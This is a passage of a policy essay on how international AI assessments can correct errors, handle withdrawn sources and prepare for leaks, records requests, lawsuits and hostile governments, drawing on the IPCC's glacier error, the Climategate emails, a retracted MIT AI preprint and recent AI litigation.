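4. If the authors accept that there is an error, staff correct a misprint straight away. For anything more serious, the authors draft an erratum, which is a published, dated correction, and the bureau approves it. If they lack the expertise, a review team with at least two outsiders drafts it within two months.
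5. If the authors reject the claim, a review group of two bureau members and at least one other expert examines it. If this group finds an error and the authors still disagree, the IPCC's chair appoints a committee of at least three experts who had no leading role in the old assessment or the current one.
6. The IPCC posts the erratum online and informs the sender. If the authors and the bureau never agree, the chair signs and publishes a "Contested Erratum" explaining that the dispute must wait for a new assessment.

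A mistake in the Summary for Policymakers takes longer to fix. The authors first have to correct the chapter it came from, and then member governments have to approve the new wording, although they can let the Executive Committee approve it instead to save time.

The protocol covers only errors of fact or accuracy that authors could have avoided with the information they had. It excludes later findings, arguments for a new interpretation, and extra sources that have no direct bearing on a factual error (IPCC, 2024). The glacier date would have qualified, because research that cast doubt on it was available before publication. The IPCC raised the 2007 sea-level range because of later modelling, so that range would not have qualified.

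The final protocol lets more people start the process than the IPCC (2010) draft, which would have allowed only senior authors and officials to do so. But the draft would have required authors who had convinced the reviewers that their text was correct to publish their reasons. Under the final protocol, they still write down their reasons, but the IPCC doesn't have to publish them.

The final version is also slower. If authors reject a claim at every stage, the IPCC can take two months to appoint each of the two review bodies, and each body can take two months to report. Up to eight months can therefore pass before anyone drafts the correction, compared with three in the 2010 draft. Lal rejected the criticism of the glacier chapter, so under the protocol his case could have lasted far longer than the ten weeks it took. The IPCC's log of open cases is private, and the protocol does not provide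 for a public warning during the review.

An AI assessment can follow the IPCC's steps for correcting errors but needs shorter deadlines, because eight months is most of the time between the UN Panel's July 2026 report and its next one in May 2027.

### What the two AI assessments do about errors

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not explain in its July report or its FAQ how to report an error or who would correct it. The Panel writes in the report that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision", but it does not describe how revision would work. The only email address at the front of the report is for copyright questions. The FAQ answers more than 30 questions, none of them about corrections.

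The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to replace the unedited version of the September brief at the same web address. Unless each version has a number and a list of changes, two officials could quote different texts from the same link without realising it.

It is easier to send enquiries about the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues give a contact address, state that the Chair has ultimate responsibility, and credit someone with quality control of the citations. But the table of contents lists no errata, and the UK government's summary of the report's principles and procedures doesn't mention errors, though it covers openness and dissent.

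The British government's website keeps a public log of changes to each page. The log for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists publication on 29 January 2025 and translations of the executive summary on 18 February. The log for the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, lists publication in May 2024 and a new link in October 2025. Neither log contains a correction, which may be because nobody found an error or because nobody had the job of recording one. The government has since withdrawn the 2025 page and sends readers to the report's own website for updates.

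Two days after the second edition came out, the Chair's office reissued its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), with a note saying that it had added a link in the first paragraph and a quotation at the end. The changes were trivial, but readers can see exactly how the two versions differ. Revisions to the report itself should be listed just as openly.

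Partner websites are harder to keep track of. On 1 June 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated its page on the second key update without explaining what it had changed. It also updated its page on the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues that day, but that page still gives the publication date as 3 February 2025, a year too early. This looks like routine maintenance, and there is no sign that anyone altered the report. But it shows why an assessment needs a list of the sites that host or summarise it, since correcting the main site does not correct the others.

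### When a source collapses after publication

Authors can also cite a source in good faith and later learn that it is unreliable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams that used the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

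MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, said that the university had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of the research. MIT asked the preprint site arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so. It did not publish the findings of its internal review, citing student privacy law. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had acknowledged in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the paper's results in academic or public discussion.

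The first full AI Safety Report came out between those dates, in January 2025, when the paper was new and economists were discussing it widely. The British government's log for that edition contains no notice about the paper, though this does not show whether the writers had used it. Acemoglu was a senior adviser for the second edition and Autor an informal reviewer, so two people who knew the problem well could warn the writers.

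Better rules on sources would probably not have kept the paper out. The AI Safety Report's criteria include influence among scientists, which the paper had. A specialist could have read the method carefully and found it convincing, because the problem was in data that outsiders could not see.

Under the IPCC's protocol, an author who cited the paper in January 2025 would have made no error, because the information that discredited it was not public until May. This rule is fair to the author, but it would leave a worthless claim in the report. An AI assessment therefore needs a separate, blame-free category for withdrawn sources.

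*The Atlantic*, an American magazine, handled this well. In January 2025, it had discussed the paper in a podcast episode, *The Scientist vs. the Machine*. The magazine kept the episode online and added an editor's note above its description. The note covers MIT's statement, arXiv's reasons for removing the paper, and the magazine's unanswered request to the author for comment.

To do the same, an assessment needs a record of which sentences depend on which source. Nobody can keep rechecking well over a thousand references by hand, so software should check each month whether any have been withdrawn. When one has, the authors decide whether other evidence supports each sentence that depended on it. If it does, they replace the citation, and if not, they withdraw the sentence. They publish a dated note in both cases.

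### Sorting reports of errors

The table adapts the IPCC's distinctions to an assessment that publishes every year. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Problem | Example | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misprint | "Unilateral" in the UN Panel's disclaimer, presumably for "unanimous" | Correct it and add it to a public list | One month |
| Error of fact in a chapter | The UN Panel's 1,000 per cent rise in Firefox repairs | Erratum with the old and new wording | Ten working days |
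| Error in the summary or a headline finding | The invented case below | Public warning, then an erratum | Two hours for the warning, one day for the erratum |
| Withdrawn source | The MIT preprint | Dated note beside the sentence | Five working days |
| Later finding | The AI Safety Report's "at least 700 million" weekly users, when the UN Panel gave over a billion five months later | Leave the text and update the figure | Next edition |
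| Difference of opinion | Salvaggio's objection that the UN Panel's definition of AI leaves out people | Reply in public | Next edition |

Some reports of errors will be mistaken. For example, a reader might notice that Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can complete software tasks of about half an hour, while the press release for the same report refers to tasks of "multiple hours". Both figures are defensible because they assume different success rates. The right response is a short public explanation. If several people make the same complaint, the wording needs to change even though the figures are correct.

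Authors will be tempted to call an error a difference of opinion, because then they don't have to correct anything. A review editor from outside the author team should therefore decide which it is. The assessment should also publish its reasons for rejecting a claim of error, as the IPCC's 2010 draft required.

### A worked case: a wrong figure three days before a summit

Suppose an AI panel releases its annual report on a Wednesday, with an executive summary in six languages, and a summit opens at 09:00 the following Monday. The panel states in the summary that 46 per cent of electricity grid operators let AI agents act without human approval, and concludes that unsupervised agents are "common" in power grids.

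At 09:00 on Friday, a researcher who ran the survey behind the figure emails the panel. Of the 200 operators surveyed, 92 used AI agents, but only 22 let them act without approval, so the right figure is 11 per cent. As in the Dutch case, a real number has been given the wrong description.

| Hours after the email | Action | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Log the email, thank the sender and save a copy of every published version | Duty editor |
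| 1–2 | Compare the sentence with the survey and classify the problem | Duty editor and review editor |
| 2 | Publish a holding statement in all six languages | Duty editor |
| 2–4 | Phone the co-chairs, the summit's organisers and any government known to be using the figure | Secretariat |
| 4–8 | Search the report, press release, slides and speeches for the figure, and decide whether the conclusion survives | Chapter's lead author and review editor |
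| 8–9 | Approve the correction | One co-chair and the review editor |
| 9 (Friday, 18:00) | Publish the correction and send it to every government | Secretariat |
| 9–30 | Replace the summary in all six languages and have a second reader check each one | Translators |
| 30–48 | Contact partner websites and journalists who used the figure | Press officer |
| 48–72 | Brief everyone who will speak at the summit | Co-chairs |
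| 72 (Monday, 09:00) | Mention the correction when presenting the report | Co-chair |

In the first two hours, the editors only have to establish whether there is a serious doubt about a prominent figure. They don't need to know the right answer before they warn readers. The holding statement could read:

> On page 9 of the executive summary, we state that 46 per cent of electricity grid operators let AI agents act without human approval. We have received evidence that this figure is wrong and advise readers not to use it. We will publish the result of our check by 18:00 today.

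If the panel has translated a template for the warning in advance, it only has to fill in the page, the claim and the time. The warning should not call the problem minor or promise that the conclusions are unaffected, since nobody has checked yet. Nobody should comment on the person who reported the problem. If the original figure turns out to be right, the panel can withdraw the warning the same evening with little embarrassment.

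By hour 8 the review editor has found that the chapter gives both percentages correctly. The mistake is only in the summary and the documents based on it. But 11 per cent does not support the word "common", so the panel cannot say, as the IPCC and PBL did about the Dutch figure, that its conclusion still holds. It publishes this:

> Correction: 11 per cent of the electricity grid operators surveyed (22 of 200) let AI agents act without human approval. On page 9 of the executive summary we wrongly gave 46 per cent, which is the share that use AI agents at all. We withdraw our conclusion that unsupervised agents are common in power grids. The figures in chapter 4 are correct. We thank the researcher who reported the error.

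Forty panel members cannot agree on a text in one afternoon, so they need to give a co-chair and the review editor this authority in advance. Every member receives the correction when it comes out and can ask to reopen the question. If the chapter's authors dispute the correction at hour 8, the panel should withdraw the figure until after the summit and publish both positions. This is a much faster version of the IPCC's contested erratum.

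Every government should get the email at the same time, so that no delegation hears about the mistake from a rival. It should contain the old sentence, the new one and a request to check speeches already written for Monday. The corrected sentence has to go out in all six languages on Friday evening, even though the full files will take until Saturday. If the full report exists only in English and French, as the UN Panel's does, readers of the other four languages can't look up the right figure in the chapter. The old files should stay online with the word "superseded" on each page, because people will already have cited them.

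The panel can wait two weeks to explain what caused the error. On Friday afternoon people would be guessing, and a wrong guess would need its own correction. Suppose the review editor then finds that someone merged two sentences while shortening the summary the night before release, and that nobody compared the result with the chapter. The panel should publish that sequence of events without naming the person, along with a new rule to prevent a repeat. For example, someone who did not write the summary could check every number in it after the last edit. At five minutes each, 60 numbers would take five hours.

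### Do frequent corrections help opponents?

People who run an assessment may worry that every correction gives their opponents something to use against them. The IPCC's experience partly supports this worry. An article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, called the glacier claim a "hoax". When the IPCC admitted the Dutch error a few weeks later, Deccan Herald described it as "a new embarrassment" and reminded readers of the glaciers. The first admission made the second more newsworthy, although the second mistake was much less serious.

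But the Cato article also quotes Pachauri's attacks on Raina to portray the IPCC as arrogant. Critics had found the glacier error themselves and would have publicised it whether or not the IPCC corrected it, but a quick correction would have left them without these quotations.

The Dutch investigation is the best evidence that openness can help. The Dutch agency PBL searched the 2007 report's regional chapters for further mistakes, watched by a parliament that had begun to doubt the whole document. PBL upheld the main findings in *Assessing an IPCC assessment* but wanted the IPCC to explain the basis of some summary conclusions more clearly. Its director, Maarten Hajer, told Nature (2010) that the IPCC's work was "not flawless but it is the best we have". Governments could give critics that answer, and it was more believable because PBL had looked for errors and published what it found.

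This is only one case, and the assessment's main findings were strong. A similar search through an AI assessment might find unsound conclusions, which would be painful for its authors but useful to governments. The climate scientists at RealClimate argued in January 2010 that people should judge an organisation by how it deals with errors rather than whether it makes any. Opponents are unlikely to apply that standard, so an assessment should make its list of corrections hard to misuse.

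A critic can easily turn a list of 40 errata into a headline about 40 errors. The assessment should therefore publish yearly totals by type, for example 31 misprints, eight factual errors in chapters and one changed finding, along with the number of reported errors it rejected. It can correct misprints in monthly batches, but it should never delay a factual correction to keep the total down. Changing the text silently would be worse than a long list of errata, because anyone who saved the original file could publish the two versions side by side.

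## Preparing for leaked messages, records requests and lawsuits

An assessment body can choose how to word its corrections, but not how its contributors word their private messages. The thousand or so emails released from the University of East Anglia in 2009 were a tiny fraction of the university's archive. They did lasting damage even though inquiries found no fraud. AI researchers' messages could become public through a similar break-in, or through leaks, records requests or lawsuits.

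### Why the East Anglia emails did so much damage

The most famous of the emails dates from November 1999, when Phil Jones, later the director of the university's Climatic Research Unit, was preparing a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. He told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" on several temperature series, in one case "to hide the decline".

The graph covered a thousand years. Thermometer records do not go back that far, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from tree rings and other natural records. Keith Briffa, a colleague of Jones, had built one series from the density of tree rings. After about 1960 the series falls, although thermometers show warming. Specialists call this mismatch "divergence" and do not fully understand it. Jones ended Briffa's series at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings.

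| Words in the email | Technical meaning | Public reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Mike's Nature trick" | A neat way of joining two kinds of data, named after a paper by Michael Mann in *Nature* | A deception |
| "to hide" | To leave out tree-ring data that no longer followed temperature | To conceal evidence |
| "the decline" | A fall in one tree-ring series | A fall in global temperatures |

Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, saw nothing wrong with shortening a series or joining two kinds of data, but they found the graph misleading because Jones disclosed neither step in the picture or the caption. Specialists discussed divergence openly in journals, but readers of the cover couldn't know about it. If they had known, some might have asked how far to trust tree rings for earlier centuries. One more sentence in the caption would have answered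 the accusation that came ten years later.

AI researchers use shorthand too. "We dropped the bad runs" may mean that the test software crashed in four of 200 runs, but it sounds like hiding failures. The message is harmless if the published paper reports the four runs and the reason for excluding them.

Other emails concerned keeping papers out of the IPCC's next report. In July 2004 Jones wrote harshly about a paper by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, who argued that economic development had distorted temperature records. The first two drafts of the chapter Jones helped lead did not cite the paper. In the final draft, the authors cited it and explained why they disagreed.

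Russell and colleagues could check what had happened because the IPCC had released the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Brian Hoskins, one of the chapter's review editors, also told them that the whole team made such decisions. Russell and colleagues concluded that Jones had not improperly excluded the paper. Without the released records, they would have had little evidence beyond an angry email and Jones's own account.

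The unit had no such defence for how it handled requests for information. In 2007 someone asked for a list of the weather stations behind its temperature record. The university pointed the requester to websites with the raw data, which were little use without the list. It promised the list only after an appeal, then took about six more months to supply it. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee sympathised with Jones's frustration in *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), but described a culture of non-disclosure that the university had supported.

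The university logged only seven formal requests about the unit from the start of 2007 to mid-2009. In five days in July 2009, it received about 60, most of them asking for confidentiality agreements on station data. This was plainly an organised campaign, and one applicant had forgotten to fill in a template and asked about "[insert 5 or so countries]". The unit had only three full-time academics, and at two hours per request, answering them all would have taken one person 16 working days. But Russell and colleagues thought the unit had helped to provoke the campaign by being unhelpful earlier.

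### How messages get out, and whose

A thief can read a whole group's discussion by breaking into one weak account, and any recipient can forward a message. Everyone who works on an assessment is therefore at risk from theft and leaks. Their risk from records requests and lawsuits depends on where they work.

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request information from public bodies. In December 2008 Jones wrote that the IPCC, as an international organisation, was above national law, and that his university therefore did not have to hand over IPCC material. The British regulator later advised Russell and colleagues that a public body's duty depends on whether it holds the information, wherever it came from. An academic on the UN Panel could easily make the same mistake about Panel material held by their university.

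British law also covers official messages on private accounts and information that a contractor holds on a public body's behalf. This matters for the AI Safety Report because its secretariat is in a government institute and Mila supplies writing staff under a British government contract. People can also ask an organisation for the information it holds about them. A Canadian critic did so after seeing an email that Jones had sent by mistake.

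Legislators can demand documents too. In the United States, a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. A letter from individual members of Congress is only a request, but a university that depends on federal grants will hesitate to ignore it.

Lawsuits can expose more private correspondence than leaks or records requests. In discovery, when parties can compel each other to hand over documents, lawyers may obtain years of emails and texts. They can also subpoena people who are not part of the case.

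The table gives the usual position for each group, though the details vary by country.

| Who | Freedom-of-information law | Legislators | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| University staff | Covers most public universities, including assessment messages on their accounts | Can press the university through its grants | Can involve staff as parties or witnesses |
| AI Safety Report's secretariat | Applies, with exemptions for frank advice and international relations | Parliament can question ministers | Possible, but government lawyers would respond |
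| UN staff | No national law applies | Cannot compel the UN | The UN has immunity unless it waives it |
| UN Panel members | Panel papers have UN protection, but a university may hold copies | Can ask about a member's other work | Panel work has protection, other work does not |
| Company employees | Covers only what they send to public bodies | Can demand the company's files | Very exposed, because rivals, authors and publishers sue AI companies |
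| Charities | Covers only what they send to public bodies | Can send letters or subpoenas | Exposed even as outsiders to a case |

A 1946 convention protects Panel members by making the papers of UN experts on mission inviolable. But if a professor discusses a draft from a university account, the university may receive a request for those messages and have to decide whether the convention applies. The UN and the university should settle that question before a request arrives.

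### Messages released in AI lawsuits

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued it, accusing its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The three-week trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. Lawyers presented emails, texts and diary entries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that people turned texts between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a former colleague into memes and parody songs.

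On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By then the messages were public. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) had written to Altman about possible conflicts of interest, citing evidence from that week's trial hearings that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held stakes in two start-ups that Altman had backed.

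Copyright cases against OpenAI have exposed the messages of more junior staff. In October 2025 a federal judge ordered the company to hand over emails and Slack messages about how it trained its models (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). That December, OpenAI (2025) objected to orders to produce 20 million private ChatGPT conversations. Panel members who paste a confidential draft into a personal chatbot account may therefore create another copy that a court can demand.

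### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In early August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes Calvin's account that a sheriff's deputy came to the door at dinner time. OpenAI wanted all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California bill that required more openness from large AI companies and protected whistleblowers. Calvin said nothing publicly until the governor had signed the bill, to avoid distracting from it.

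On 19 August a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The Decoder reports that OpenAI demanded Johnston's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that delivery by a sheriff was standard. He also said that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. This explains why OpenAI might ask who funded Encode, but it is a much weaker reason for wanting private messages about a state bill. OpenAI did not sue either organisation, and the court dismissed Musk's claims the following May, but both non-profits had to deal with the demands in the meantime.

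### Congressional demands

Congress does not appear to have subpoenaed any AI safety researcher or funder so far, but its members have written several letters. In one, House lawmakers told NIST, the US standards agency, to hold AI safety research to normal scientific standards. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connects the letter with concern about RAND, which had taken money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz also demanded answers from the Future of Privacy Forum about its use of federal grants, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

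On 21 July 2026, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American AI policy. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), focuses on a network of left-wing organisations allegedly linked to China and names no safety researchers. But the members also asked whether any organisation that campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent. A charity that has overseas donors and publishes on either subject should have its funding records in order.

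AI companies have received more letters from members of Congress than researchers have. House Democrats asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and complained that it had not released the relevant logs, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. By 10 August, The Next Web had counted five congressional letters to AI companies that summer, but no hearings or subpoenas. If a company hands over its files on an incident, they may include emails from the outside researchers who investigated it.

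One recent case in climate science is closer to what an AI assessment might face. In April 2026 members of Congress sent a letter questioning the affiliations of a National Academies committee that was assessing how climate change affects extreme weather. The letter complained that some committee members had ties to non-profits that support climate lawsuits (Office of Rep. Franklin, 2026).

The second case came from the other party. On 12 November the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, told more than 30 people, companies and agencies to preserve their records (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026). The recipients included John Christy and Judith Curry, two climate scientists who had helped write a sceptical climate assessment for the US Department of Energy in 2025.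 Her instructions covered personal property and, for agencies, encrypted messages. People running an assessment should therefore expect such demands from whichever side dislikes its findings.

### The message attributed to Bengio

A message about disagreements inside the UN Panel became public in 2026 without a lawsuit or a theft. It appears in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides prepared that May for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly by Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. The slides are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks.

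In a message on a slide headed "From Yoshua Bengio, Chair UN Panel on AI", the writer regrets that the Panel has no working group on AGI. He says members are much more worried about current harms, inequality and human rights, and that there is "pushback against what is more hypothetical". He expects the Panel to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow. He says the resistance comes from members with industry ties "but also from ordinary academics".

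It isn't clear whether Bengio meant this for publication. Glenn gives no date or source and doesn't mention permission. Bengio knew Glenn from serving on an expert panel that Glenn chaired, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). He could have sent the text as a private reply or supplied it for the meeting. A private reply is more likely, because the remark about members with industry ties would be unusually blunt in a statement for diplomats, but this is a guess. Either way, the message was useful to Glenn, because another slide has a proposal for the Panel to set up a working group on AGI.

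Opponents could use the message to argue that a co-chair wanted the Panel to adopt his own fears, or that company employees weakened its findings. But if the message is genuine, it undermines Tucker and colleagues' suspicion that prominent members had tilted the July report towards catastrophic risk, because it describes most members trying to give that risk less emphasis.

The prediction soon proved wrong, since the Panel's September brief was about loss of control. Members may have changed their minds, or the writer may have been describing an early draft. If the July report had recorded this disagreement, the slide would have contained very little new information.

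### Practical measures and their costs

Publishing review comments, replies and dissents with each report is the best protection, because it leaves less for a leak to reveal. It also gives investigators better evidence than emails, as it did in Jones's case. But someone has to prepare the files and remove personal details, and some reviewers will write more cautiously. Reviewers who face danger in their own countries could comment under a number instead of a name.

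An assessment also needs a written retention policy, which specifies what people keep and for how long. The periods below are suggestions, and a lawyer should check them against the rules in each country involved.

| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Drafts, review comments, replies, dissents and decisions on conflicts of interest | Permanently |
| Messages that explain why authors changed a finding | Until two years after the next edition |
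| Travel, scheduling and routine chat | 90 days, then automatic deletion |
| Anything covered by a request, subpoena or preservation letter | Until a lawyer confirms that nobody needs it |

Sorting messages would take the UN Panel's 40 members nearly seven hours a week in total if each spent ten minutes on it. Routine deletion can also destroy messages that would have helped. In some of the stolen emails, Briffa insisted on expressing uncertainty properly, and Russell and colleagues quoted those emails in the unit's favour. The policy also has to cover backups. Central staff at East Anglia did not understand that they had years of old emails on a backup server, and the intruder copied them.

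Every contributor should have an account that belongs to the assessment and use it for all related work, including chat. A UN account would strengthen the claim that UN Panel members' messages are UN papers. Contributors who work for companies could also keep drafts off their employers' servers. If contributors use their own phones instead, a lawyer may have to search through family messages for relevant ones. People will find a second account annoying and sometimes forget to use it. A shared system is also a more attractive target for thieves, so it needs strong login security.

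One named person should answer requests and have the authority to overrule senior scientists. At East Anglia, the manager responsible for information requests felt like "the bull's eye at the centre of the target" and may have lacked the standing to challenge professors. This person should answer simple requests within days and post the answers publicly so later applicants can find them. Where a member's university has the legal duty to reply, the two should agree in advance how to consult each other. Russell and colleagues also recommended sending test requests from outside, which would cost little.

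Finally, an assessment should help people whom opponents single out. In 2010 Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, demanded records about five research grants involving Mann, who had taught at the University of Virginia. The university fought the demand in court for almost two years and won. Johnston had no institution of that size to help. A lawyer who charged $500 an hour and needed 40 hours to respond to a subpoena would cost $20,000, a serious sum for a charity with one employee. An assessment could keep a law firm on call or buy insurance. A colleague could also screen abusive messages so the person under attack doesn't have to read them.

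### Why deleting messages after a request makes things worse

In May 2008 Jones asked Mann, "Can you delete any emails you may have had with Keith re AR4?" AR4 was the IPCC's 2007 report, and critics had been requesting correspondence about it. That December Jones told another colleague that he had deleted "loads of emails". The university's information manager warned him against deleting emails.

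Russell and colleagues found a clear incitement to delete emails but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information after it was requested. Britain's deputy information commissioner indicated that the law might have been broken but that it was too late to prosecute. British law makes it a crime to destroy requested information to prevent its release. In the United States, deleting documents that a court or Congress has demanded can count as obstruction.

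The deletions probably didn't work, because many of the emails seem to have survived on the backup server. Recipients also have copies, which they may choose to keep. Russell and colleagues rejected the allegation that Jones and Briffa had misused the IPCC's process. Disclosing the emails in 2008 would have been embarrassing, but the request to delete them made an awkward exchange look like a cover-up.

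Deletion can also expose material that would otherwise stay private. Courts normally protect what lawyers tell their clients, but in one of the copyright cases a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data that came from LibGen, a pirate library. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) explains that the messages could help show wilful infringement, which carries higher damages.

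When a request arrives, the first step is therefore to switch off automatic deletion for everyone it might concern, and the second is to call a lawyer. The lawyer may well find good grounds to withhold some messages. A public body can refuse openly, give its reasons and let a regulator decide, but only if it still has the messages.

### How much deliberation to make public

To work well, scientists need enough privacy to tell a colleague that a famous paper is poor, or to try out an argument and drop it the next day. If they expect every message to become public, they will move to phone calls, which leave no record that could clear them later. Members from countries with repressive governments might stop objecting altogether.

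American rules on federally funded research are a sensible guide to which records should be open to request. After Congress extended freedom-of-information law to research data in 1998, officials defined the data as the factual material needed to validate findings, excluding drafts, peer reviews and communications with colleagues. Russell and colleagues wanted the British regulator to consult on a similar distinction.

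An assessment should be more open than that about peer review, because governments rely on its judgement and can't check that judgement by repeating it, as they could with an experiment. It can publish review comments and dissents while keeping the conversations private. Some members may then dissent to please an audience at home, but they would have to give reasons that others can check.

Some East Anglia scientists called their critics' work "crap" in emails that were later stolen, and an archive of review comments would not have made that look better. But an insult alone rarely discredits a finding if readers can look up how the authors reached it.

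## Keeping an assessment going when governments are hostile

Published review comments help people check how authors reached a finding, but they won't satisfy a government that doesn't want the assessment to exist. The IPCC rewrote its procedures in 2010 and 2011, and its largest funder still announced in January 2026 that it was leaving. People who run an AI assessment therefore need to know how much good procedure protects them and what other protection they need.

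### How much trust was lost after 2009, and for how long

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared two representative surveys of American adults, one of 2,164 people in autumn 2008 and one of 1,001 people around New Year 2010. Between the surveys, trust in scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by nine points to 74 per cent, and the share who thought warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 per cent.

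The second survey ended before the IPCC withdrew the glacier claim on 20 January 2010, so it comes closer than most polls to measuring the effect of the stolen emails alone. But the emails can't have caused the whole decline. Gallup had already found belief in global warming falling in spring 2009, months before the break-in, and a recession had given Americans more urgent worries.

Only 29 per cent of the adults surveyed had heard about the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at all. Of those who had followed it, 53 per cent said they now trusted climate scientists less, or roughly 13 per cent of all adults. The split was strongly political, with 80 per cent of the conservatives who had followed the story reporting less trust, against 9 per cent of the liberals. The figures on trust come from only about 250 people, who were describing their own change of mind, so someone who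 had never trusted climate scientists could easily have ticked "much less trust".

Public interest in the "climategate" scandal faded quickly. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) describes William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith's study of Google searches. Searches for "climategate" halved every six days, as fast as searches about the golfer Tiger Woods's affair that winter. People searched for "global warming hoax" more in the year before the scandal than in the year after. Anderegg said the belief that these events had permanently damaged public trust was "just not true". But searches measure curiosity better than trust, since people who have decided that scientists cheat have no reason to look up the scandal again.

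The surveys point to a slower recovery. By May 2011, according to Leiserowitz and colleagues, 64 per cent of Americans thought warming was happening, which reversed half of the earlier decline, but trust in scientists had risen only to 76 per cent. Over a longer period, the loss of trust disappears. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that 72 per cent of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2006, and 74 per cent did in 2020. In the group's June 2010 survey, one in four respondents remembered hearing about mistakes in the IPCC report, and most of them could not recall details.

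A small group did not forget the emails. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) quotes the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky's prediction that some people would still be making up theories about them in 30 years.

Who lost trust matters more to an assessment body than how far average trust fell. Distrust concentrated among one party's voters can become policy when that party wins an election, while the same amount spread across the population has little political effect. None of these surveys shows that the emails led to the US withdrawal in 2026, and many American conservatives had opposed climate agreements long before 2009. The emails gave people who already doubted the science another reason to doubt it, and better procedures afterwards were unlikely to regain their trust.

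### The US withdrawal from the IPCC

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the same reason for leaving all 66, that membership was contrary to American interests. Trump did not mention the glacier error, the emails or the IPCC's review procedures, so correcting errors or disclosing interests could not have met his objection.

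The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving. A government stops taking part, as the US had done a year before its withdrawal. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal, the US delegation missed the March 2025 plenary in Hangzhou, its first absence since 1988, and the next one in Lima. NASA ended its contract to run the technical support unit for Working Group III. It also abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, one of that group's co-chairs.

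The US had given the IPCC about $67 million over the years, roughly 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the EU, the next-largest direct contributor. It gave nothing in 2025. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that the IPCC's budget is about $9 million a year and that its trust fund had lost roughly 30 per cent of its value, partly because the US had not contributed.

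When Trump cut US contributions in 2017, other countries gave more. This time the IPCC reported an "accelerating decline" in total contributions. At the March 2026 session, the head of the UN Environment Programme warned that the IPCC was spending more than it received and that its trust fund would soon run out if this continued, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

American scientists stayed, though. Their government nominated no authors for the current reports, but they were nominated through other channels, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at US institutions. A new alliance of American universities and research institutions raised money for travel, and several charities helped. The scientists could stay because IPCC authors are volunteers with their own employers, whereas government delegates would have left with the delegation.

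### The dispute over the IPCC's timetable

Governments that stayed in the IPCC have delayed its decisions more than the one that left. The current assessment cycle began in July 2023, and at six meetings in a row governments have failed to agree when the three working groups should publish their next reports. In earlier cycles, they took between seven months and just under two years to agree on a timeline, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff.

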